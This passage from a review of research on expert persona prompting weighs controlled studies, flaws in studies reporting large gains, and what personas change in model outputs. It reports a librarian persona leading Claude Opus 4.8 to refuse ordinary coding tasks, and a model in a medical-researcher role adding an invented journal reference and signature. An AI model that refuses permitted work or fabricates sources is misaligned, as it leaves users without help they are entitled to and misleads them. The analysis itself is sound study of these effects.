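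The fidelity results are similar. The largest Llama and Gemma models performed in the expected order of the personas' education levels on 51% to 88% of tasks. But on 74% to 88% of tasks, it made no significant difference whether the expert persona's field was the right one, a related one or the wrong one.

### Large losses from irrelevant details

Personas with an irrelevant name or favourite colour could lower a model's score far more than expert personas raised it, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The share of tasks that these irrelevant personas significantly affected ranged from 14%, for colours in the smallest Qwen model, to 59%, for colours in Llama-3.1-70B and names in Llama-3.1-8B.

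Some of these effects are probably due to chance, because the robustness measure selects the worst persona from the results. Selecting the best persona for each question causes the same problem in the opposite direction. If names had no effect, and each had an independent 2.5% chance of appearing significantly worse than the baseline, at least one of the twelve would appear harmful on about 26% of tasks. For six colours, the figure would be about 14%, as low as the lowest result in the study. These are rough estimates, because the comparisons share a baseline and so aren't independent.

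Chance cannot plausibly explain a rate of 59% or a loss of almost 30 points. The regression, which covered all models and tasks and did not pick out the worst persona, also found significant losses from names and colours. Some of the loss could still come from the answer-extraction program missing correct replies.

However, on 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, every name or every colour in the set of irrelevant personas did significantly better than no persona. A gain from an expert role on such a task would not show that its expertise mattered.

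Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three remedies. The first told the model to use relevant expertise and ignore attributes that don't bear on the task. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, and the third combined the two. Overall, these methods weakened the effect of expert roles and did not make models more robust. In the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, however, they reduced the harm from irrelevant details while keeping expert roles harmless. Answering first without a persona is a sensible precaution for such models, but it also reduces the persona's influence and so leaves less reason to assign one.

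### Do the results hold for newer models?

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may benefit less from an expert role, because many of them write out their reasoning before answering, regardless of the role they are given. But larger models gained more from roles written for the question, so a more capable model could conceivably make better use of a role.

In the most direct recent test, *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. They wrote several-paragraph biographies of two software engineers and a research librarian, and used each as a system prompt for twelve coding tasks with five runs each. The table gives the average share of automated tests that the code passed, excluding six GPT-5.5 replies that hit the length limit.

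| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Engineer who favours careful structure | 0.869 | 0.957 |
| Engineer who favours minimal code | 0.897 | 0.960 |
| Research librarian | 0.671 | 0.945 |

Neither engineer persona improved on the baseline, but a perfect score would have been only 8 points higher on Opus and 3 points higher on GPT-5.5. There were small drops in score, but the estimates were too imprecise to show either that the personas did harm or that they made no difference.

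The librarian's low score on Opus came largely from refusals. Of 60 replies, 55 included a disclaimer about being a librarian and not a programmer, and 12 contained no code and scored zero. The other 48 must have averaged about 0.84, so the refusals account for roughly two-thirds of the drop. GPT-5.5 received the same biography and wrote the code. However, the difference in correctness between the two models is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for there being only twelve tasks.

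*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) also tested reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture in Nigeria. Its ten personas combined five roles, including a teenage boy, a married woman and a professor, with two Nigerian states. On average, the personas changed the accuracy of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, by only 0.3 points. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost 8.5 points, but about 60% of its replies were empty because its reasoning had used up the token limit. The study averaged the professor with the other characters, so its result is better evidence about personas in general than about experts.

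*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found losses on knowledge questions but gains for some reasoning models on other tasks. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks ranging from writing to maths, expert personas generally lowered the scores of ordinary chat models but raised those of two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. The gains came mainly from reasoning, coding and science tasks. However, randomly chosen personas helped these two models almost as much as matching experts did. The paper's explanation is that any long, structured prompt triggers the kind of reasoning the models learned from R1, whichever character it describes.

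## Why do some studies report large gains, and how should such scores be reported?

Some studies report gains of 10, 40 or 60 percentage points from a role, compared with less than a point in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues. In most of these studies, the prompts differed in more than the role. The role prompt also restated the task, changed the form of the answer or led the model to write out its working. Some researchers also tried many role prompts and reported only the best one.

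### Roles that make a model show its working

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on twelve reasoning benchmarks with a two-stage prompt. For each type of task, the researchers wrote a message assigning a suitable role, such as an excellent maths teacher whose student is asking the question. They then sampled several replies from ChatGPT and kept the one that seemed most immersed in the role. They put the message and the chosen reply before every question, as if the model had already accepted the role. The table shows accuracy in percent on six of the benchmarks, along with the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to the question without a role.

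| Benchmark | Task | No role | "Step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | Join the last letters of four words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Coin Flip | Work out which way up a coin ends | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Shuffled Objects | Follow objects that people swap | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| AQuA | Algebra problems with five options | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
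| GSM8K | School maths problems | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |

On the first three tasks, ChatGPT wrote out little or no reasoning unless the prompt encouraged it. The role raised accuracy on these tasks by 41 points on average. On the other nine benchmarks, where ChatGPT already wrote out its reasoning, the average gain was 3 points. Kong and colleagues conclude that a role acts as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning. The results for "Let's think step by step" support this conclusion, since that prompt also produced large gains on the first three tasks, and larger gains than the role on two of them.

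*Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024) tested other models on the same twelve benchmarks. A persona raised GPT-4's score on Last Letter from 19.8% to 92.8%. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, scored about 86% with or without one. GPT-4 could evidently do the task without a persona, and its low score probably came from answering too quickly. Last Letter accounts for more than three-quarters of GPT-4's total gain on the six non-arithmetic benchmarks. The persona lowered Llama 3's score on seven of the twelve benchmarks.

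The gains on AQuA and SVAMP need another explanation, because ChatGPT already reasoned step by step on those questions and telling it to do so added at most a point. Expertise doesn't explain most of the gains either. When Kong and colleagues tried other roles on AQuA's 254 questions, ChatGPT scored 60.2% as a mathematician and 59.8%, or one question fewer, as either a farmer or a police officer. The farmer role raised the AQuA score by about six points, compared with ten for the maths teacher role, and the SVAMP score by about seven, compared with eight and a half.

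The wording of the introduction also affected the score. "You are a math teacher" in a single message gave 57.1% on AQuA, nine more correct answers than with no role. The full two-message version gave 61.4%, which rose to 63.8% when the model's reply ended with an invitation to explore the wonders of mathematics. The reported ten-point gain thus comes from the best of four wordings, all tried on the same 254 questions.

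Kong and colleagues also tested whether the prompt's length explained the gain. On Last Letter, the model scored 60.8% with the role message alone. Adding a generic reply, in which the model offered to help without mentioning the role, raised the score to between 69.4% and 75.6%. The in-character reply was shorter than any of the generic ones but raised the score to 84.2%, so length alone does not account for the gain.

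However, the reply in character also repeated the task, as it included an offer to help with "concatenating the last letters of several words". A brief reply to the same role message, without that phrase, scored 74.2%, about the same as the generic replies. The last ten points may therefore come from repeating the instructions rather than from deeper immersion in the role, which is the explanation Kong and colleagues suggest.

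### Longer answers that a judge prefers

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) claimed that an expert identity can make a model's answers drastically better. For each request, GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph about the ideal expert to handle it, then answered as that expert. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones. It rated the expert's answer better in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary answer better in 23%.

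There was no answer key, so these figures measure GPT-4's preferences, not accuracy. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words compared with 108. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a possible sign of thoroughness, but it may also have influenced GPT-4's judgments, and they did not control for it. When a fixed sentence asked the model to imagine being an expert in the field, its answers averaged 109 words.

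The detailed identities can also outline the answer. For the request "Make a list of 5 possible effects of deforestation", Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an example identity to imitate, an environmental scientist who knows about habitat loss, greenhouse gas emissions, water quality, soil erosion and the emergence of diseases, which are already five effects. Writing such a paragraph gives the model a chance to plan its answer, which may well improve it. But a prompt containing the same plan without the scientist might work equally well, and Xu and colleagues did not try one.

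*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) reports a replication that measured accuracy. The researchers tested six chat models on 750 questions, which they picked by hand because many benchmark questions contain errors. Expert prompts raised accuracy by 1% on average, with a p-value of 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. This doesn't support the idea that expert prompts make answers more accurate, but it doesn't refute the original result either, since that concerned a judge's preferences.

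Vaugrante and colleagues also tested "Let's think step by step" and found an average change of 0%. They suspect newer models have learned to reason this way by default, which could also explain why the expert prompts added so little.

### A gain of 44 points and a loss of 34

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and reports gains of up to 44 points. Its role prompt tells the model it is an expert in some profession and should use that expertise "to think step-by-step before answering". The study also includes a prompt that only tells the model to think step by step, which is therefore the fairest comparison.

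The 44-point gain comes from Gemma3-12b, an open-weight model from Google. The table shows its accuracy in percent on that benchmark and four other sets of questions.

| Questions | Form of the answer | No role | "Step by step" | Best role with "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (algebra section) | Set by the prompt | 86.10 | 85.68 | 86.60 |
| GSM8K | Number | 86.20 | 85.22 | 88.02 |
| AQuA-RAT | Letter, A to E | 20.87 | 23.23 | 67.32 |
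| RACE-h (reading) | Letter, A to D | 23.70 | 57.55 | 84.02 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | Letter, A to D | 85.39 | 32.80 | 51.40 |

Gemma3-12b solved 86% of the algebra problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. But its score without a role on AQuA-RAT, the algebra benchmark that Kong and colleagues call AQuA, makes it appear to know almost no algebra, since blind guessing would earn 20%. Khan and colleagues told the models which output format to use for MATH, and the best role then added only half a point.

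The most likely explanation is that the role prompt changed how Gemma3-12b wrote its answers, and that the scoring program extracted answers more accurately from the new format. The program takes the first token that fits the expected format, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a reply that opened with "A train leaves" could count as a choice of option A. It also looks for phrases like "The answer is", but the paper doesn't make clear which rule comes first. In the paper's sample replies to one AQuA-RAT question, Gemma3-12b puts its letter inside typesetting code when it has no role, and in ordinary text when it has a role and the step-by-step instruction.

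This is an inference from the scores, because Khan and colleagues did not analyse the errors. But differences between placements of the same role support it, since moving part of an instruction is unlikely to remove a model's knowledge of algebra. As a "mathematics educator", Gemma3-12b scored 50.79% on AQuA-RAT when the role came before the question and 58.66% when it came after. When the role instruction was split around the question, the model scored 23.23%, the same as when it was told to think step by step without a role.

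The loss on OpenBookQA, from 85.39% to 51.40%, doesn't show that roles do harm either. The step-by-step instruction alone lowered the score to 32.80%, so the role prompt did better than its closest comparison. The effect of a role is easier to isolate in Gemma2-9b, an older model, because Khan and colleagues also tested it with a role but no request for reasoning. It scored 88.6% with neither, 88.8% with a role alone, 47.6% with the step-by-step instruction alone, and 36.8% with both.

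Some scores are too low to be explained by a lack of knowledge. Phi4-14b scored 6.8% on OpenBookQA when prompted as an expert polymath, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 52.6% when the same role description was split, with part placed before the question and part after. The scoring program probably often found no answer in the replies or picked up the wrong letter.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much this step can matter by applying three extraction rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B replies to 1,319 GSM8K problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%, while a rule that looked for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. This 36-point difference came entirely from the scoring.

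Such errors can also affect one condition more than another. In *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of models before and after reinforcement learning, an extraction program found an answer where none was stated in 10.0% of the base model's replies and 4.2% of the trained model's. A role could produce a similar imbalance by changing the style of the replies. Kong and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the model its own reply and asking it to complete a sentence such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is".

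Khan and colleagues also argue that role prompts remain useful now that some models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, because a role is a cheaper way to improve an ordinary model. They did not test this. None of their 20 models was trained to reason this way, and they describe the effect of roles on such models as unexplored in their limitations section.

### The best of many prompts

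Khan and colleagues tested 24 role prompts per benchmark (eight roles in three positions) on three of OpenAI's smaller models. Their main results give only the best of the 24, next to a single score for each baseline. The appendix lists all 24 scores, so readers can calculate the average. These are the results on AQuA-RAT, in percent.

| Model | No role | "Step by step" | Worst role prompt | Average of 24 | Best role prompt |
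|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76.0 | 71.7 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 69.3 | 62.6 | 73.4 | 78.7 |

On average, roles lowered the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano below both baselines, although they helped all three models if we count only the best prompt. The gain looks more solid for GPT-4o-mini, where 20 of the 24 prompts beat the step-by-step instruction.

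The best roles were also strange choices for algebra. The physician role scored highest in GPT-4.1-nano, and the literacy specialist scored highest in the other two models. When the role came before the question, the mathematician finished last or second to last of the eight roles in all three models.

Khan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that suitable roles work best, based on how often each role beat the baselines across all 20 models. But most of the open-weight models were tested only with the two roles they had picked as most suitable. For arithmetic, most of these models picked the mathematician, so that role had far more chances to beat the baselines than the physician did.

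Choosing the best of many scores produces an apparent gain even if all the prompts are equally good. With a true accuracy $a$ and $N$ questions, a single score has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

An accuracy of 70% measured on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points. If a tester tries 162 personas, the number in Zheng and colleagues' study, and all have that same true accuracy and independent errors, the highest score will be about 2.7 standard errors above the true value on average. The best persona would then appear to score 78% or 79%, a gain of between 8 and 9 points that would disappear on new questions. On 2,410 questions, the false gain would be about 2.5 points.

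In practice the false gain is smaller, because all the personas answer the same questions and mostly get the same ones right. The invented model described earlier always gets the same 60% of questions right and the same 20% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the rest, so its scores vary between personas only because of that last group. On 200 questions, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best of 162 personas would beat the average by about 4 points. On 2,410 questions, the gap would be a little over 1 point.

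Reporting the score of the best prompt has misled readers about other prompting tricks. Vaugrante and colleagues examined a study that added emotional appeals to prompts, such as "This is very important to my career", and reported a relative improvement of 115% on one group of tasks. That figure came from the best of eleven appeals. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged all eleven, the improvement was 4.42%.

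Choosing a prompt for its high score can also make a later comparison unfair. Khan and colleagues took the best role and position for each of six models and removed the word "expert". On AQuA-RAT, four models got worse, one improved and one stayed the same, while on OpenBookQA all six got worse. They see this as evidence that the word matters, but some of the original prompts' high scores were partly luck, so almost any change to the wording would tend to lower the scores. A fair test would choose the role and position separately for each wording, or fix them in advance.

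*What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) counted 2,086 papers matching "prompt engineering" in one online archive for 2025. With that many experiments, some will find a large gain by chance, and those will be overrepresented in the literature if striking results are more likely to be published.

### Reporting a role's effect

A study needs a no-persona baseline and at least one control prompt that resembles the role prompt in everything except the role. The control should be about as long, give the same instructions about reasoning and answer format, and describe the task if the role prompt does. An irrelevant role, such as Kong and colleagues' farmer, makes a useful second control.

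The final answers also have to be easy to identify in every condition. Vaugrante and colleagues asked each model to write its final answer after a fixed marker, and combined automatic scoring with manual checks. They found that simple pattern-matching rules were generally too vague. *SLMJury* (2026) describes a program that searches multiple-choice replies from the end, so that a model's final choice overrides any options it considered earlier.

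Testers should check a sample of replies from each condition by hand and report how many the program could not read. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) checked 200 replies this way and found its program was right 98.5% of the time. But one overall figure can hide problems with particular models. In *ABCD* (2026), the main extraction rule worked on over 95% of replies from most models but on only 70% to 80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because those models left out spaces.

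Researchers who want to report the best persona should choose it on one set of questions and measure its effect on a different set. The same applies to every other setting. Kim and colleagues, for example, used a model to choose between answers with and without a persona, and they tuned that model on four benchmarks that also appear in their main results.

The spread across prompts matters as much as the best score. Kim and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer AQuA questions as a "Math teacher", a "Mathematician" and a "Math Tutor". The three scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, although the roles are nearly the same. Researchers who tried only one role could have reported a gain or a loss, depending on which they chose. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend reporting averages instead of selected results, along with p-values, model versions and test dates. *What You Prompt is What You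 Get* proposes "prompt cards" to make prompts more transparent.

Finally, the statistical test should compare the two conditions question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the persona, and $c$ the number it gets right only without it. The persona's effect and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

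In one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons on AQuA, the persona corrected 40 answers and spoiled 35, a gain of 2.0 points with a standard error of 3.4. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large well over half the time. If the persona had corrected five answers and spoiled none, the gain would also have been 2.0 points, but chance would produce a difference that large only about 6% of the time. Readers who see only the two accuracy scores cannot tell these cases apart. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no paired tests and advise caution about their smaller gains.

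Detecting a small effect also takes many questions. Suppose a persona changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of questions and truly raises accuracy by one percentage point. A tester would need about 7,800 questions, around thirty times as many as AQuA has, for an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level.

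## What does a persona change if not accuracy?

An expert role does little to improve accuracy, but it clearly changes how a model replies. Answers become longer and more technical, and the model gets worse at following exact formatting rules. A role that stresses safety makes the model refuse more requests. These are mostly changes in the model's tendencies rather than its abilities, but a grader can easily mistake one for the other.

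### Lower exam scores and more refusals

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason tried to explain why personas seem to help with some tasks and hurt with others. They tested six open-weight models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with twelve personas. Eight were experts in a kind of task, such as writing, maths or coding, and four described a way of behaving, such as "critic" or "safety monitor". Each persona came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") to a description of about 150.

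On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, the score was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to come from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, but with this many questions chance can't explain the drop.

The results on open-ended tasks are much less certain. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded replies to the 80 tasks in MT-Bench from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the score for extracting information from a text by 0.65 and lowered the coding score by 0.65. But each category has only ten tasks, so a drop from 9 to 2.5 on one task would lower the average by 0.65. The margins of error on the two coding scores are 0.58 and 1.0. A fuller table in the same paper lists the extraction gain for Qwen2.5-7B as only 0.20.

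The safety monitor persona had a larger effect. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful, the long version raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals on 79 prompts. The label "You are a safety monitor" produced half of this gain on its own. The long version is partly an instruction to refuse, because it also includes a line about keeping "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the persona also made models refuse harmless requests.

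They conclude that personas strengthen what a model learned in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but interfere with its recall of what it learned earlier from predicting text. Two patterns support this. Longer personas caused both larger losses on MMLU and larger gains in refusals. Models that respond more strongly to system prompts also had larger losses and gains.

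However, the sorting of tasks into the two groups looks fitted to the results. Hu and colleagues list reasoning without examples among the abilities that come from the original training, but they attribute the improvement on MT-Bench's reasoning tasks to better formatting. They also count science tasks, which improved, as formatting, and humanities tasks, which got worse, as factual recall. Mistral-7B doesn't fit the explanation, because with matching expert personas it got worse in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, which a persona should have improved.

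The full results also show how little the expertise mattered. "Average persona" in this table is the mean over all twelve.

| Model | MT-Bench, no persona | Average persona | Matching expert | MMLU, no persona | Average persona | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
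| Llama-8B trained on R1's reasoning | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen-7B trained on R1's reasoning | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

On MT-Bench, the matching expert never beat the average persona by more than 0.04 points. Only one of the two models trained on R1's reasoning improved overall.

Llama's MMLU result suggests a problem with the scoring. With a persona, its score on social-science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Hu and colleagues had no social scientist among their twelve personas, so they used a non-expert one, "a highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant". Disrupted recall can't easily explain a score below chance. The test is scored from the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. The persona may have made the model more likely to begin a full sentence instead, which would make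 those probabilities a poor measure of its knowledge. The controlled accuracy studies included similar Llama and Qwen models and found no average loss of this size.

Since personas seemed to help with some requests and hurt with others, Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a system that decides when to use them. The model writes sample requests suited to each persona and answers them with and without the persona. It compares each pair of answers in both orders and keeps the persona's answer only if it wins both times. They then train a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the weights, to reproduce the winning answers without a persona in the prompt, and train a gate to select which requests use the adapter. On Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench rose from 7.56 to 7.76 and MMLU stayed at 71.7%, largely because the gate sent only about 6% of MMLU questions to the adapter. PRISM changes the weights, so its gains don't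 show what a persona prompt can do by itself.

### More depth and less clarity

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in six fields. They compared a prompt with no role, one with a single-line role such as "You are an expert economist", and one with a detailed role that a search program and another model had picked to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers on six five-point scales without knowing which prompt had produced them.

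| Prompt | Expert depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Average of all six scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| One-line expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

Personas made answers deeper but less clear, leaving the average scores almost identical. In-role answers contained more specialist terms, caveats and structured recommendations. Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology, which explains some of this difference. The one-line expert persona produced about two-thirds of the detailed roles' gain in depth and half their loss of clarity.

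Answers with detailed roles had the best average in medicine (4.46, against 4.39 with no role) and psychology, while answers without a role scored best in finance, law, science and technology. Roles slightly raised scores on requests for advice, such as one about chest pain on the stairs, but lowered them on requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation. Xiao and colleagues suggest that caution and structure help a person make a decision, whereas jargon makes an explanation harder to follow. This is plausible, but the gains are only a few hundredths of a point and depend on giving all six scales equal weight. Answers without a role were the clearest in every field, so a reader who cares mostly about clarity would do better without one, even for medical questions.

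### Missed instructions

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* reports larger drawbacks. It started from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role. Ji and colleagues wrote a version of each request without the role, then added the same rules to both versions, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences. A program checked whether the responses followed the rules. Qwen3.5-397B graded the rest on scales from 1 to 5, using yes-or-no checklists based on the version without a role. The table shows five of the eight models.

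| Model | Followed all rules, no role | Followed all rules, with role | Change in expert depth | Change in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 |

Across all eight models, the share of replies that followed every rule fell by 17 to 30 percentage points when they were given a role. In one example, a user wanted a search pattern for finding mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, a breakdown of the pattern and a usage note. These additions contained four commas, although the reply stated that the pattern itself had none.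 Adjusting for length barely changed the overall result, even though longer replies have more room for such mistakes.

Length accounts for part of the gain in depth. In the four Qwen models, the average gain was 0.97 points, but only 0.46 among pairs of replies with similar lengths. Longer replies also gave the models more chances to make things up. Ji and colleagues found unsupported details in 7.3% of Qwen3.5-397B's in-role replies, most often statistics and names. The average score for avoiding such details changed little, and in the Qwen models the difference disappeared after adjusting for length.

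### What a model tends to do and what it can do

Another of their examples shows how a score can rise without any new ability. A user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images did not exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study, and later in the conversation it added a journal reference and a doctor's signature that had no basis in the request. Its score for expert depth rose from 1 to 5. The role made the model willing to write the study, but nothing in the example suggests that it had been unable to do so before.

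In contrast to a capability, a tendency (or propensity) is how a model usually behaves. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe the difference mathematically. Let $x$ be a model's level of some capability and $d$ the difficulty of a task. The chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(s(x-d)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and $s$ sets its steepness. More capability always helps. For a tendency of strength $z$, success instead requires $z$ to lie between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$:

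$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(s(z-l)\big)\,\sigma\big(s(u-z)\big)$$

The constant $A$ scales the peak to 1. One such tendency is the readiness to answer when unsure. Too little of it makes a model withhold answers it knows, and too much makes it guess confidently. Both lower its score, although its knowledge is the same.

System prompts can effectively shift a model's tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models graded instructions to be more or less risk-averse, introverted, inclined to prefer red to blue, or willing to answer beyond their knowledge. They used easy questions so that ability would not affect the results. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the requested and measured levels had a correlation of at least 0.9. Introversion was the hardest to shift.

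A persona can therefore raise or lower a score by shifting the model's tendencies toward or away from what the task needs. For example, the librarian persona made Claude Opus 4.8 refuse coding tasks. Roles that led ChatGPT to write out its working are another example, since "Let's think step by step" had much the same effect without a character.

If a plain instruction or an unrelated role produces the same performance, the expert persona has probably changed only what the model tends to do. The case for a change in capability would be stronger if the model solved problems as an expert that it could not solve under any other reasonable prompt. None of the three studies of open-ended answers tested for this or compared the expert persona with a plain request for specialist detail.

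### Why expert-sounding answers score well

Graders can reward the signs of expertise even when the content is wrong. While building PRISM, Hu and colleagues first had each model grade its own answers one at a time, and Mistral-7B rated the maths persona's answer higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. But when Qwen3-32B graded Mistral's answers on MT-Bench, the same persona lowered the maths score from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral was rewarding wordy, step-by-step answers whether or not the maths was correct. Using a separate grader doesn't entirely remove the problem. They explain the persona's gain on science tasks by saying that it adds no facts but brings answers closer to the format the grader rates highly.

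Formatting alone can strongly sway AI graders. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI graders chose answers with headings, bullet points and similar formatting over plain prose with identical content 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who rated the same 30 pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Claimed authority can also sway AI graders. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" on pairs of answers changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 18 percentage points. The graders' written explanations rarely mentioned the labels. Earlier research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references, like the one the "Medical Researcher" produced, sway both AI and human graders.

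Human graders need to know the subject to avoid these mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers reported more factual errors when a model had been told to sound less assertive, but expert annotators found fewer. Specialists are also better at catching invented figures. In *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), human experts often marked down a model's answers about energy costs when the numbers were plausible but made up, while GPT-4.1-mini often gave those answers between 7 and 9.

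Ji and colleagues checked their grader against three people, who agreed with it about as often as they agreed with one another. But the people used the same checklists, so this shows that the grader applied them much as a person would, not that the advice in the replies was sound. When four AI graders scored the same 200 pairs of replies, all four gave the in-role replies higher marks for expert depth, by between 0.05 and 0.37 points, but they disagreed on whether those replies were also more correct. Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated them slightly more correct (by 0.08 and 0.02), while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated them less correct (by 0.07 and 0.15).

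## Does a model know less when it plays someone who knows less?

Playing a less knowledgeable character sometimes lowers a chat model's score a lot and sometimes makes almost no difference. The simulator theory predicts large drops from such roles, so these roles test the theory better than expert roles do. Some models from 2023 did score much lower, though a large part of the drop came from refusals to answer. Newer models playing schoolchildren answer far more questions correctly than real schoolchildren do.

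### Playing people aged 2 to 60

An early experiment found roughly what the theory predicts. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues had Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model, play a gambling game as people of different ages (*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, 2023). The game, a two-armed bandit, works like a pair of slot machines, each with its own average payout. Each play pays close to that machine's average. The player gets ten plays and sees the results of the earlier ones, so a good strategy is to try both machines and then stay with the better one.

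Vicuna played 12,000 games at each of the main ages. Its average reward rose with the age of the persona up to 20, and there was no significant change between 20 and 60. Llama 2 70B, a larger model, showed a similar rise up to 20. To see how the style of play changed, Salewski and colleagues modelled the chance of choosing machine 1 as

$$P(\text{machine 1}) = \Phi(\beta_1 V + \beta_2 R)$$

where $V$ is how much better machine 1 has looked so far, $R$ is how much more uncertain its payout is, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. Up to age 20, $\beta_1$ rose and $\beta_2$ fell, so older personas relied more on past payouts and explored less. Psychologists have found the same difference between children and adults.

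Vicuna may have understood the game just as well when playing a child, despite the lower rewards. A program picked each move at random, using the probabilities Vicuna gave to "1" and "2", so a young persona could earn less even if Vicuna still gave the better machine the higher probability.

Salewski and colleagues also tested expert personas on MMLU. Vicuna scored highest as an expert in the question's subject, lower as an expert in another subject from the same broad field, and lowest as an expert in a different field. When it played the matching expert, it scored above 60% on world religions but close to chance on high school macroeconomics.

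This ranking cannot show that an expert persona works better than none, because every condition included a persona. Suppose a model scores 60% without a persona, 60% as the right expert and 50% as the wrong one. The right expert ranks above the wrong one, but is no better than using no persona. The closest conditions to a baseline were "neutral" personas, such as "average student", which could themselves lower the score. In ChatGPT, even these did about as well as experts from the same field.

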